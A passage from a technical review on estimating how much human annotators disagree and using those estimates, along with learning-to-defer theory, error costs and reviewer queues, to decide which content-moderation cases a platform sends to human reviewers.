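With three annotators, the observed disagreement score is on average two thirds of the true score, and with ten it is nine tenths. Population geneticists have the same problem when they estimate the chance that two copies of a gene differ. *An Unbiased Estimator of Gene Diversity with Improved Variance* (Harris and DeGiorgio, 2016) gives the standard correction for independent samples: multiply the observed score by n/(n − 1), where n is the sample size.

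Without this correction, having only a few labels per item can make direct prediction less accurate than a classifier, reversing the advantage in the theorem. Suppose the annotators and the model are given the same text and 60% of people would call a comment toxic, so the true score is 0.48. A direct model trained on uncorrected scores from three labels per item would learn to predict 0.32. A classifier would do better because the share of "toxic" labels is correct on average, however few labels there are. It would learn to predict 0.6, which gives the correct score of 0.48. If some items have more labels than others, the uncorrected scores also make the heavily labeled items look more contested.

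Entropy has no correction factor that works for every item. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the approximation that observed entropy falls short of true entropy by (K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where K is the effective number of possible labels and n is the number of labels collected. For three labels on a yes/no question, that is 0.24 bits. The approximation is rough for so few labels. For a comment that 60% of people would call toxic, the exact shortfall is 0.31 bits.

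### How few labels limit measured accuracy

Correcting the average does not reduce the noise in each item's score. Suppose that each of three annotators calls a comment toxic with probability 0.8. All three say "toxic" with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and "not toxic" with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so they are unanimous 52% of the time. The true chance that two people differ is 0.32, but with three labels the corrected score can only be 0 or 0.67, so it is always wrong for this comment.

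A test that uses such votes penalizes a perfect model. Imagine that half the comments in a test set are like this one and the other half never divide anyone. The test counts a comment as contested if at least one annotator dissents. A model that knows exactly which comments belong to which half would get these results:

| Labels per comment | Average observed score (true score 0.32) | Divisive comments with a unanimous vote | Best possible AUROC |
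|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 52% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 33% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1% | 0.99 |

The same limit applies to the blur tests. If the four levels of blur were equally common, a model that knew the exact level for every image would have an AUROC of about 0.883. The direct model's AUROC was 0.880 on SVHN, almost at this limit, and 0.853 on CIFAR-10, only 0.03 below it.

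Correlations have a similar ceiling, the square root of the reliability of the human ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation between items that would persist with new raters. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that a model's correlation with average ratings of how safe places look in images can reach at most 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. These ceilings are for average ratings and do not apply directly to disagreement scores.

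*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports figures for disagreement itself, using 3,113 sentence pairs that 100 people each labeled with the same three categories as AmbiEnt (implied, contradicted or left open). Entropy computed from three of a pair's 100 labels had a correlation of only 0.44 with entropy computed from all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten labels and 0.85 with twenty.

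Estimates of these ceilings are uncertain when there are few labels. Inoshita estimated what share of an emotion classifier's errors no model could avoid, using texts with an average of 3.41 annotators each. The estimates ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the method. Only the much weaker claim that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable held up under all of Inoshita's checks.

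Having few labels per item harms training less than testing, because errors in individual votes partly average out over many items. Kohli trained classifiers on different numbers of labels per item and compared the entropy of their predictions with the entropy of all 100 human labels. The correlation was 0.48 after training on majority labels, 0.57 with three labels per item, 0.63 with twenty and 0.65 with all 100. Kohli used all 100 labels to decide when to stop training, so a project with only three labels per item might do somewhat worse.

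If the test had also used three labels per item, all these correlations would have been lower. Multiplying them by 0.44 gives a rough estimate of about 0.25 for the model trained on three labels per item and about 0.29 for the one trained on 100. Both would have looked poor, and a small test set might not have shown which was better.

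## The mathematics of deciding which cases go to a human

Whether a person should review a comment depends on how much people would disagree about it, what the review costs, and whether it would improve the decision. The oldest mathematical treatment of this choice considers only the cost. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) traces it to C. K. Chow's papers from 1957 and 1970.

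Under Chow's *reject option*, a classifier can decline to classify an item at a fixed cost c, while a wrong classification costs 1. If the model is right with probability m, classifying the item has an expected cost of 1 − m. Declining is therefore cheaper when

m < 1 − c

If c is 0.2, the system declines every item on which the model is less than 80% sure. On a yes/no question, m is at least 0.5, so a system with c above 0.5 would never decline.

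### From rejecting to deferring

Chow's cost doesn't depend on who takes over the case or how well they handle it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces it with the expected loss of the person who takes over, and calls this *learning to defer*. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumors without pigment. The reject option would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should probably defer less often on their cases. The reject option is the special case in which the doctor's expected loss is the same for every patient.

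Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best possible rule when all errors cost the same. Write x for the model's input, Y for the correct label and M for the expert's label. The system should defer if

P(M = Y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(Y = k | x)

The left side is the expert's chance of being right, and the right side is that of the best possible classifier. If the classifier is 70% sure and the expert would be right 60% of the time, the classifier should decide. If the classifier is 90% sure and the expert would be right 95% of the time, the expert should decide, unless the penalty for consulting the expert is more than 0.05, where an error counts as 1.

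To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier. The outputs s add up to 1, and the loss on each training example is

−log s(Y) − [M = Y] log s(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise, so training raises the "defer" output on the kinds of cases the expert gets right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the output for label k approaches P(Y = k | x) / (1 + a) and the "defer" output approaches a / (1 + a), where a is the expert's chance of being right. Picking the largest output therefore gives the rule above. Training both parts together also lets a model with limited capacity focus on cases the expert gets wrong.

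### Why a random reviewer can't beat the majority label

Learning to defer requires a correct label, which isn't obvious for a contested item. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, acknowledge that deferral would be ill-posed without a consistent source of truth for assessing experts.

A common substitute is the label of another annotator. Suppose that the reviewer comes from the same population as this annotator and sees the same text as the model. The next calculations are not from any of these papers, but they follow from Mozannar and Sontag's rule. The reviewer's label and the reference label are two independent draws from the label distribution p, so they match with probability

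P(M = Y | x) = Σ pₖ² ≤ max p × Σ pₖ = max p

On the comment that splits annotators six to four, a random reviewer matches the reference 52% of the time, while a system that always answers "toxic" matches it 60% of the time. The two rates are equal only when everyone agrees or when the votes are spread evenly over the labels that people chose. A trained system like Mozannar and Sontag's would output about 0.39 for "toxic", 0.26 for "not toxic" and 0.34 for "defer", so it would not defer.

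The sum Σp² is also 1 minus the chance that two annotators differ, so a random reviewer matches the reference less often as this disagreement score rises. Using the majority label as the reference makes the reviewer look even worse compared with a model that knows the majority, because the reviewer matches that label 60% of the time and the model always does.

Real models don't always know the majority. On a yes/no question, let p now be the share of people who hold the majority view, and q the model's chance of choosing it. A random reviewer matches another annotator's label more often than the model does by

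(2p − 1)(p − q)

Sending an item to a random reviewer helps only if p, the chance that the reviewer's label matches another random person's, is greater than q, the chance that the model's label does. If the model performs at chance on a two-label task, q is 0.5, and review raises the match rate by 50 percentage points when everyone agrees but by only 2 points when people split six to four. The best items to send are therefore those on which people agree and the model performs near chance, such as a greeting in a dialect it handles poorly.

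The same reasoning extends to cases in which the annotators and the reviewer all see context that the model lacks. The reviewer then matches another annotator with probability 1 minus the true disagreement score, averaged over the possible contexts. An ideal direct prediction of disagreement equals the average disagreement score, so the system should defer to the reviewer if the predicted disagreement is no greater than the model's chance of being wrong. For the reply "You're unbelievable", which is an insult in half of its threads and a compliment in the rest, the predicted disagreement is 0 and the model's chance of error is 0.5. The system should defer because people who see the thread would agree on the label. Escalating the items with the most predicted disagreement does nearly the opposite of what this rule recommends.

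### What else a reviewer can contribute

Escalating contested items can still make sense, but the reason has to be something other than a second opinion from the same population.

One reason is extra context. Madras and colleagues assume that the person has information the model lacks, and Mozannar and Sontag allow for it. A platform can also show the person more information, such as the rest of a thread, but reading it takes time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses both the expert and what to show them. For a given expert, extra information is worth acquiring exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for acquiring it.

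Access to the thread can change which expert is best. For example, a general moderator might misjudge 20% of comments with or without the thread, while a dialect speaker misjudges 30% without it and 10% with it. If reading the thread counts as 0.05 of an error, the dialect speaker's total loss with it is 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the general moderator without it. The platform should therefore choose the dialect speaker and provide the thread, although the general moderator is better when neither has it. The system has to make this choice before anyone reads the thread, so it relies on how much threads have helped with similar comments.

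If the reviewer is a platform's policy team with the final say on what the platform's rules prohibit, its decision is the reference label. M then equals Y by definition, so the reviewer's chance of being right is 1, however much the annotators disagree.

Escalation makes decisions more consistent only if the reviewers share detailed guidelines or the platform turns their decisions into precedents for later cases. An automatic rule treats identical comments identically, but two randomly chosen reviewers would disagree 48% of the time about a comment that splits reviewers six to four.

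Finally, users may see a decision as more legitimate if an accountable person or a panel representing the people affected makes it. Legitimacy concerns who ought to decide, so a reviewer's match rate can't measure it.

### What a panel adds

A platform can send a comment to several reviewers and follow their majority. If they vote independently and each holds the majority view of the population with probability p, a panel of three reaches that view with probability

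p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The table applies this formula and its equivalent for five reviewers. These are binomial calculations, not experimental results:

| Share of people who hold the majority view | One reviewer | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Using three reviewers instead of one raises the chance of finding the majority view by 4.8 percentage points when a comment splits people six to four, and by 9.6 points when it splits them eight to two. If p is the share of people who hold the majority view, the gain is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is largest when p is about 79% and 0 when people are evenly split. Panels are least effective at finding the majority view on the most contested comments. For a six-to-four split, a platform would need about 40 reviewers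 to find the majority view 90% of the time.

A panel also reveals disagreement. If the population splits six to four on a comment, three reviewers would not all agree 72% of the time. However, a model that predicts label distributions well can already estimate both the split and the majority view, so votes cast without discussion by people from the same population add little.

Discussion might add more, because reviewers can point out things that others overlooked. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) offers indirect evidence, since its groups consisted of language models. Eighteen model reviewers rated each of 100 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, then discussed them in groups of three. The groups' consensus ratings predicted the human reviewers' verdicts better than pooled individual ratings did. The improvement over the average of a group's own three opening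 ratings was small, a quarter of a standard deviation. Discussion among people, including moderators, may work differently, since a confident or senior member can sway the others.

Panels also raise the question of whom to consult and how many people each case needs. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer*, extend the "defer" output to several experts. Their model gives a score to every possible label and every expert, and the system consults the k highest-scoring ones. Each expert has a cost of

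α × [expert is wrong] + β

where α is the penalty for an error and β is the consultation fee. The same trained model works for any k, and an adaptive version chooses k separately for each input. A platform could thus let the classifier decide an easy case alone and consult three people on a hard one.

In tests on CIFAR-10 (small images) and SVHN (house numbers), the adaptive version balanced accuracy and cost better than consulting a fixed number of experts. Those images have correct labels, however, so the tests don't cover cases with no single right answer. The training objective also adds up the chosen experts' individual costs, so it doesn't represent what they might achieve together by voting or discussion.

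### The costs of leaving, removing and escalating

So far, every error has cost the same. In moderation, leaving a threat online may do much more harm than removing a harmless joke. Yadav gives each possible action its own expected cost, where p is the share of annotators who call the comment toxic:

- Leaving the comment up costs C_fn × p.
- Removing it costs C_fp × (1 − p).
- Escalating it costs C_h.

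C_fn is the cost of leaving up a toxic comment, C_fp is the cost of removing a harmless one, and C_h is the cost of a review. Yadav uses 5, 1 and 0.5. The cheaper automatic action then costs the smaller of 5p and 1 − p. This is the *decision risk*, the expected cost of what the system would do without a person. Escalation pays only when the decision risk is above 0.5, which requires both

5p > 0.5, so p > 0.1

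1 − p > 0.5, so p < 0.5

Leaving and removing cost the same at p = 1/6. Yadav gives this threshold and notes that escalation saves nothing at an even split. The rest of the table is a new calculation from the same costs, with the chance that two annotators differ as the disagreement score:

| Share who say "toxic" | Disagreement score | Cheaper automatic action | Decision risk | Saved by escalating |
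|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | Leave | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.18 | Leave | 0.50 | 0 |
| 16.7% (1/6) | 0.28 | Either | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.42 | Remove | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | Remove | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.48 | Remove | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 90% | 0.18 | Remove | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The six-to-four comment has one of the highest disagreement scores in the table, but escalating it loses money. Leaving toxic comments up is so expensive that the system should remove this one, and a review costs more than the 0.4 it could save. The comment that only one person in six calls toxic is much less contested, but it is the best one to escalate. The disagreement score is also the same for a comment that 10% of people call toxic and one that 90% do, although escalating the first breaks even and escalating the second loses more money than any other in the table.

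Disagreement and decision risk coincide as criteria when both kinds of error carry the same loss. If that loss is 1 and a review carries a loss of 0.4, escalation lowers the expected loss when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and lowers it most when p is 0.5. How far the two criteria diverge depends on the losses, and Yadav points out that choosing these is a contested value judgment. A platform with a limited number of reviews should rank comments by decision risk, which requires a good estimate of p. Yadav also compared this ranking with other escalation signals in a simulated review queue.

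The flat cost C_h assumes that the reviewer has the authority to settle the matter, so that the decision carries no further cost. If the reviewer is instead a random member of the population, and another member's label is the reference, the reviewer's decision has an expected error cost of

(1 − p) × 5p + p × (1 − p) = 6p(1 − p)

This is never less than the decision risk. At p = 0.6 it is 1.44, compared with 0.4 for removing the comment. A random reviewer sometimes leaves the comment up and sometimes removes it, and mixing two actions can't give a lower expected loss than always taking the better one. Even free reviews from such a person would not be worthwhile, so the earlier result about match rates also holds when some errors are worse than others.

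### Limited reviewers and growing queues

A fixed review cost also doesn't account for the shortage of reviewers. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, according to Lykouris and Weng, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer. While a post waits for review, it stays up or down, perhaps wrongly, and delays the posts behind it.

In Lykouris and Weng's model, the system's only information about a post is its type, while a reviewer can see how harmful the particular post is. Let r be the expected loss per period while the automatic decision stands, and ℓ the number of periods for which people view the post. The expected loss is rℓ if nobody reviews the post, and at most rd if a reviewer reaches it after d periods.

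In a simple example, a platform receives one post per period, all of the same type, and has one reviewer, who finishes a review in any period with probability 0.5. An ideal system would have half the posts reviewed immediately, for an average loss of 0.5rℓ per period. Reviewing nothing doubles this to rℓ. Sending every post to the reviewer leads to a long-run average loss of at least two thirds of rℓ, because the queue keeps growing and many posts reach the end of their life before the reviewer gets to them. A fixed threshold does no better, because it sends either all posts of the same type or none.

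Lykouris and Weng instead compare the benefit of a review with the current backlog. The system sends a post to the queue if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β sets the balance between unreviewed errors and delay. With one type of post, they set β to 1/√ℓ. If ℓ is 100 and r is 0.4, the left side is 4, so the system admits new posts while no more than four are waiting. The guaranteed limit on the extra loss then grows with the square root of ℓ. For the simpler policies above, the extra loss can grow in proportion to ℓ.

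The rule's loss stayed close to the ideal benchmark in a simulation where the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to staffing and the arrival rate.

Platforms often use two thresholds and send reviewers the posts whose expected harm falls between them. Lykouris and Weng object that this overlooks the spread of possible harm. For example, one type of post might always have a harm of 0.1, while another has a harm of −2 nine times out of ten and +8 otherwise. The first is borderline, but a review would never change the decision to remove it. The second has an expected harm of −1 and looks safe to leave up, but reviewing it would prevent an expected loss of 0.8 per period.

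The choice of cases also determines what the system can learn. In another of Lykouris and Weng's examples, 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts fill the review queue and no reviewer sees a video. The system gets no labels for videos, so it keeps leaving them up. As a remedy, they reserve a priority place for one post at a time whose label would improve later decisions.

A more recent model adds the cost of future delays to the cost of each review. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy defers an answer when its expected error cost exceeds this total. In their experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting case costs 0.03 per period. The expert has a 0.35 probability of finishing a case in any period. If delays were ignored, the system would defer every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right.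 When delays are included, their formula gives a limit of at most about 69%, even when nobody is waiting, and the limit falls as the backlog grows.

A backlog has a similar effect on the moderation costs above, if one treats it as an increase in C_h:

| Cost of a review | Escalation pays when the share who say "toxic" is |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | between 4% and 80% |
| 0.5 | between 10% and 50% |
| 0.7 | between 14% and 30% |
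| 0.9 | never |

When reviewers have time to spare, comments that about half of people call toxic are worth escalating. As the queue grows, these comments stop being worth escalating well before those that about one person in six calls toxic.

Both queueing models assume perfect reviewers. In Lykouris and Weng's model, reviewers see the true harm of every post, and in Saketos and colleagues' model, they are always right. If reviewers would disagree about a post, a review may remove only part of the expected loss r. A platform that adopts the admission rule should count only that part, which could be zero if the reviewer is chosen at random and has no extra context or authority.

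## Experiments with models trained to predict disagreement

Every method of choosing comments for review needs an estimate of how people would label a comment that nobody has labeled yet. Models can learn to make this estimate in three ways, which need different training data:

| Design | What the model learns to output | Labels needed per item | Must the data show who gave each label? |
|---|---|---|---|
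| Direct disagreement prediction | The disagreement score | At least two | No |
| Classifier-derived score | The label distribution | One or more | No |
| Annotator-level model | Each annotator's label | One or more | Yes |

An item with a single label has no visible disagreement, so it can help train a classifier but not a direct model. A platform can also use the classifier's output to compute any disagreement score, as well as the decision risk, which can't be computed from a disagreement score alone. An annotator-level model can also estimate how a particular group would split, but it needs either many labels from each annotator or a description of each annotator.

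### Early experiments on images

Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, predicted whether ten people would give the same answer to a question about an image. Their data contained 459,861 questions, such as "What food is on the plate?", with ten typed answers each. They counted a question as agreed if at least nine answers matched word for word after minor cleaning. About half of the questions met this threshold. They trained direct models on 248,349 questions about photographs and tested them on 121,512 others.

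For comparison, they ranked the same questions by a question-answering system's confidence in its answers. Their best model beat this ranking by 12 percentage points on average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the questions people disagreed on first. The model relied mostly on the wording of the question. It predicted agreement on questions that began "What room" and disagreement on those that began "Why", and the image helped only with counting questions. Because "minor" and "underage" counted as different answers, the model also learned to predict differences in wording, not just differences of opinion.

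Gurari and Grauman then simulated a system that collects five answers to the questions with the most predicted disagreement and one answer to the rest. It captured the same variety of answers as random allocation with about 20% less work. In one comparison it needed 92,180 fewer answers, saving about 19 forty-hour weeks of work. Disagreement was the right criterion here because the goal was to find every answer people would give, whereas a moderator has to reach one decision.

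Raghu and colleagues compared direct prediction with a classifier on photographs of the retina. Doctors had graded the images on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Each image typically had only one to three grades. The models had to predict whether the chance that two grades differ was above 0.3, and with two or three grades, a single dissenting doctor is enough to pass that threshold. A second task was to predict whether the variance of the grades was high:

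| Model | AUROC for disagreement | AUROC for high variance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic classifier | 0.734 | 0.706 |
| Improved classifier | 0.766 | 0.706 |
| Best direct model | 0.781 | 0.748 |

The theorem in favor of direct prediction applies here, because the doctors had information beyond the image, such as the patient's medical history. But much of the gap on the first task came from how the classifier was trained and calibrated. When Raghu and colleagues retrained its last layers on images with several grades and recalibrated its probabilities, direct prediction's lead shrank by about two thirds, to 1.5 percentage points.

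The direct model also depended on the classifier. There were too few images with several grades to train a large network, so Raghu and colleagues trained a small one on the classifier's internal features. When they used the classifier's final outputs instead, the direct model's AUROC fell to 0.759. The internal features evidently contain information about disagreement that the final outputs lack.

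A smaller test set had more reliable labels. Each image typically had more than ten grades from individual doctors, mostly specialists, and a consensus grade that three doctors had agreed on after discussion. The models ranked the images by how far individual grades would fall from the consensus. The best direct model's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the true ranking, and the best classifier's had 0.66. Raghu and colleagues also ranked the images using grades from a few randomly chosen doctors. Using four doctors per image gave a correlation of 0.64, and using five gave 0.68. They conclude that, on average, the direct models were about as good as five doctors and the classifiers about as good as four.

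This comparison favored the doctors because the calculation measured their grades against the consensus, which the models did not have. The calculation also requires a consensus, which doctors can often reach by examining an image together, but people who disagree about a comment because of their values may not.

### Modeling the people behind the labels

Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's labels on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labeled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. The model has one shared language model and 18 small output layers, each trained on one annotator's labels. For a new post, it predicts 18 votes, and the variance of those votes is the disagreement score.

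This variance tracked the annotators' real disagreement better than two common measures of uncertainty from a model trained on majority labels: the model's output probability, and how much its output changed when parts of the network were randomly switched off. The annotator-level model also did better on five of six emotions, all except joy, in a set of about 54,000 Reddit posts.

However, a direct model that Davani and colleagues trained on the Gab posts did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. The advantage over the usual measures therefore seems to come from training on the disagreement rather than from representing each person separately. The target in all of these correlations is crude, since the variance of three yes/no votes can only be 0 or 0.22.

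A separate output for each annotator added only about two minutes to a 20-minute training run, but this approach requires many labels from each one. The Gab annotators had labeled an average of 4,807 posts each. In the Reddit data, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels for training, and some had no examples of a given emotion.

When each person has labeled only a few items, a model can use descriptions of the annotators instead. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone’s Voice Matters*, added age, gender, race and other details to a direct model that predicts the share of annotators outside the majority. They first tested the text alone on five datasets, with very uneven results. Two of the datasets also described the annotators. On one of these, a collection of social media posts labeled for offensiveness, the mean squared error was:

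- 0.086 with the text alone
- 0.086 with the text and a list of all its annotators' details
- 0.033 with the text and one annotator's details at a time.

It is odd that one annotator's demographic details helped when the full list did not, because the list contains the same details and more. In the one-at-a-time version, each post appears once per annotator with the same target, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may work as oversampling. If copies of a post ended up in both the training and test data, the model could have memorized the post's score. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that demographics help.

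Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give stronger evidence. They used 107,620 online comments that five people each had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. A typical annotator had rated only about 20. Their model receives a comment and a few sentences about one rater, including demographics and answers to survey questions such as whether toxic posts are a problem. It then predicts that person's rating. The average error in predicting the variance among the five raters was:

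| Input | Error in predicted variance |
|---|---|
| Text only | 1.16 |
| Text and demographics | 1.01 |
| Text and survey answers | 1.00 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.78 |

The model in the last row is a 33% improvement on the one in the first. But the better model used data on the five people who had rated each comment, and a platform that is deciding whether to ask anyone doesn't have five raters yet. The text-only model was also a weak baseline, because it predicts the same rating for everyone who reads a comment, so the spread of its predictions would always be 0. These results show that raters' backgrounds and opinions affect how much they disagree, but not that a platform could predict a new comment's variance 33% better.

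Fleisig and colleagues also predicted which group a comment targets and how members of that group would rate it. The error in predicting the group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. They suggest sending a comment to moderators when the targeted group's predicted view differs from the majority's. A general disagreement score could miss such a comment if the group is small.

A platform can also decide in advance which groups to consider. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) predict how members of one group would label a post about another. They need to know only which group each annotator belongs to. With 10 annotator groups and 20 target groups, a separate output for every pairing would mean 200 outputs, many with little data. Gupta and colleagues give each group its own module and add the outputs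 of the two that apply, which takes 30 modules. This improved toxicity predictions for groups on two datasets. A platform can also choose how much weight each group gets. The spread between groups would still understate disagreement if members of the same group disagree, so one version of the model also represents differences within groups.

### Three tests on offensive language

A platform may have little information about a new comment besides its text. Zhang and Çöltekin used three datasets to test how well models can predict disagreement from text alone. The toxicity comments come from the same collection that Fleisig and colleagues used.

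| | Offensive language | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 35,800 | 5,990 | 106,000 |
| Ratings per item | About 4 | About 11 | About 5 |
| Scale | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |

A pretrained encoder turned each text into a list of numbers, and a small network made predictions from them. Zhang and Çöltekin used half of each dataset for training, a quarter to decide when to stop training and a quarter for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. The direct model learned to predict the variance of the ratings. Its training targets included the n − 1 correction, so having few ratings per item didn't bias them downward.

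Zhang and Çöltekin trained four other versions of the network to predict the distribution of ratings, and computed the variance from that. The versions differed in how they penalized errors. One used the *earth mover's distance*, the least total distance that votes must move to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one. Moving a vote from 0 to 4 counts four times as much as moving it from 0 to 1. Another used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ignores the distance between ratings.

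| | Offensive language | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, direct | 0.389 | 0.424 | 0.308 |
| Rank correlation, distribution | 0.371 to 0.393 | 0.445 to 0.454 | 0.298 to 0.307 |
| Mean squared error, direct | 0.195 | 0.197 | 1.005 |
| Mean squared error, distribution | 0.206 to 0.251 | 0.197 to 0.216 | 1.056 to 1.179 |

The two methods ranked items about equally well, with correlations differing by at most 0.03. The direct model had the lowest squared error, or tied for it, on all three datasets, as expected since it was trained on the variance itself. The distribution models are the better choice for a platform that wants to use both a disagreement ranking and decision risk, because they rank about as well and also predict the shares needed to calculate decision risk.

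A simpler model ranked almost as well as the direct model. Zhang and Çöltekin converted each rating to a yes if it was above the middle of the scale and a no otherwise, then trained a model on the share of yeses. Its rank correlations were 0.344, 0.435 and 0.290, and it beat the direct model on hate speech. But it predicted the size of the variance poorly, with a squared error of 2.203 on the toxicity data. A platform that already has a classifier trained on vote shares could therefore use it to choose items for a fixed quota of reviews, but not to apply a variance threshold.

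Correlations of 0.3 to 0.45 are useful but modest. Suppose predicted and observed disagreement have a rank correlation of 0.4 and follow a joint normal distribution. If the platform sent reviewers the quarter of comments with the highest predictions, about 44% of those comments would be among the quarter with the most observed disagreement, compared with 25% under random selection.

The models look much better on another of Zhang and Çöltekin's measures, which tests whether they can tell if an item had any disagreement at all. Every model had an *F1* of about 0.92 on the toxicity data. F1 combines the share of flagged items that had disagreement with the share of items with disagreement that were flagged. But around 85% of those comments had some disagreement, so a model that flagged every comment would also score about 0.92.

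### Why polarized comments look less polarized

All the models' predictions stayed too close to the middle of the range. On average, the models predicted higher variance for comments with higher observed variance, but they underestimated the highest variances and rarely predicted 0 when all annotators agreed.

The problem was worse for the opposition index, which is 1 when half the annotators are at each end of the scale. The models could distinguish comments with no opposition from those with a moderate amount. But when the observed index was close to 1, they predicted only about 0.4. If a platform escalated comments with a predicted index above 0.8, it would miss most of the comments whose observed index was that high.

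Zhang and Çöltekin suggest three reasons. There were few polarized comments to learn from, a few careless ratings can make an ordinary comment look polarized, and some of the opposition comes from the annotators' politics or experiences, which the text does not reveal.

Chance alone can produce much of this pattern, even if every annotator is careful. Suppose that half of all people would rate a comment 0, a quarter would rate it 1 and a quarter would rate it 2. Its true opposition index is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. About 9% of random samples of four people would contain two 0s and two 2s, giving an observed index of 1. A perfect model would still predict 0.375, so it would seem to badly underestimate the comment's index. If moderately divisive comments are much more common than truly polarized ones, many of the comments with an observed index of 1 will be only moderately divisive.

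The figure of 0.4 therefore doesn't show how much polarization the models miss. To find out, researchers would need to collect many more ratings for the comments in the top group, preferably from new people, and recompute the index.

### Can models do better with text alone?

The same kind of noise lowers the correlations. In Kohli's data, disagreement scores based on ten labels per item had a correlation of 0.74 with scores based on 100 labels. If the hate speech ratings are about as reliable as those ten-label scores, a measured correlation of 0.45 would correspond to about 0.6 with noise-free scores. This estimate is rough because the tasks and disagreement scores differ. Zhang and Çöltekin also used a small encoder, which they note may lose some information when it converts the text into numbers.

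Simple features of a text predict disagreement much less well. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, examined the same 3,113 sentence pairs as Kohli for words that affect logical inference, such as "not", "every" and "most". These features explained only a few percent of the variation in entropy and could not identify the most contested pairs. Each pair had 100 labels, so noise does not explain the weak result. Kohli's trained classifiers reached a correlation of 0.65 on these pairs, so the text contains information about disagreement, but little of it is in the logical words. Nakamura and colleagues tested six general features of political texts and found that only length was significantly associated with disagreement among people, who disagreed more about longer texts.

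The Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition for models that predict divided labels, offers a broader test. Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the 2025 edition, according to Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. In one part they predicted each item's label distribution, and in the other they predicted individual annotators' labels. The table compares the best distribution predictions with a baseline that always gives the most common distribution in the training data:

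| Task | Items | Annotators | Baseline error | Best error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 19% |
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 36% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 500 | 4 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 70% |
| Inference between sentences | 500 | 4 | 0.595 | 0.233 | 61% |

The tasks use different units, but their reductions can be compared. The reductions were much larger on the two tasks where four people had each labeled the whole dataset. The leading systems on those tasks also used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, so the results don't show what a model can predict from the text alone.

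The irony task is closer to content moderation, because many people each labeled a small part of the data. Even the best system's estimate of the share of people who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average. This is half its error score, which adds up the mistakes in both labels' shares.

The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's labels and then combined the predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the runner-up, a language model that received examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The winning team found that such examples produced large gains, while demographics made almost no difference. On irony, though, the winner tied with a system that predicted the distribution of labels from the text, without explicit information about annotators. Modeling individuals may help little when the labels come from hundreds of people and the goal is only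 to predict how they split.

The competition doesn't show a platform how well a system ranks items by disagreement, because none of its measures tests this. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) also reports that the order of five annotator-aware models changed with the measure. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so Leonardelli and colleagues caution that the results don't show how the systems would handle new people. Those would include any moderators and users who never labeled training data.

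A 2026 competition on detecting sexism, described in UNED's *Why EXIST?*, supplements text and labels with brain activity, heart rate and eye movements recorded while people view the content. These signals might help explain why people react differently. But someone has to view a post to produce them, so a platform can't use them to decide whether a new post needs a human reviewer.

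## Experiments with model confidence and language-model panels as substitutes

Training a model to predict disagreement usually takes thousands of items that several people have labeled. A platform that has just written a new rule, or that moderates a language with little data, may have no such items. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including arguments about what is offensive, so the platform might be able to use their answers instead of new labels to predict where people would disagree.

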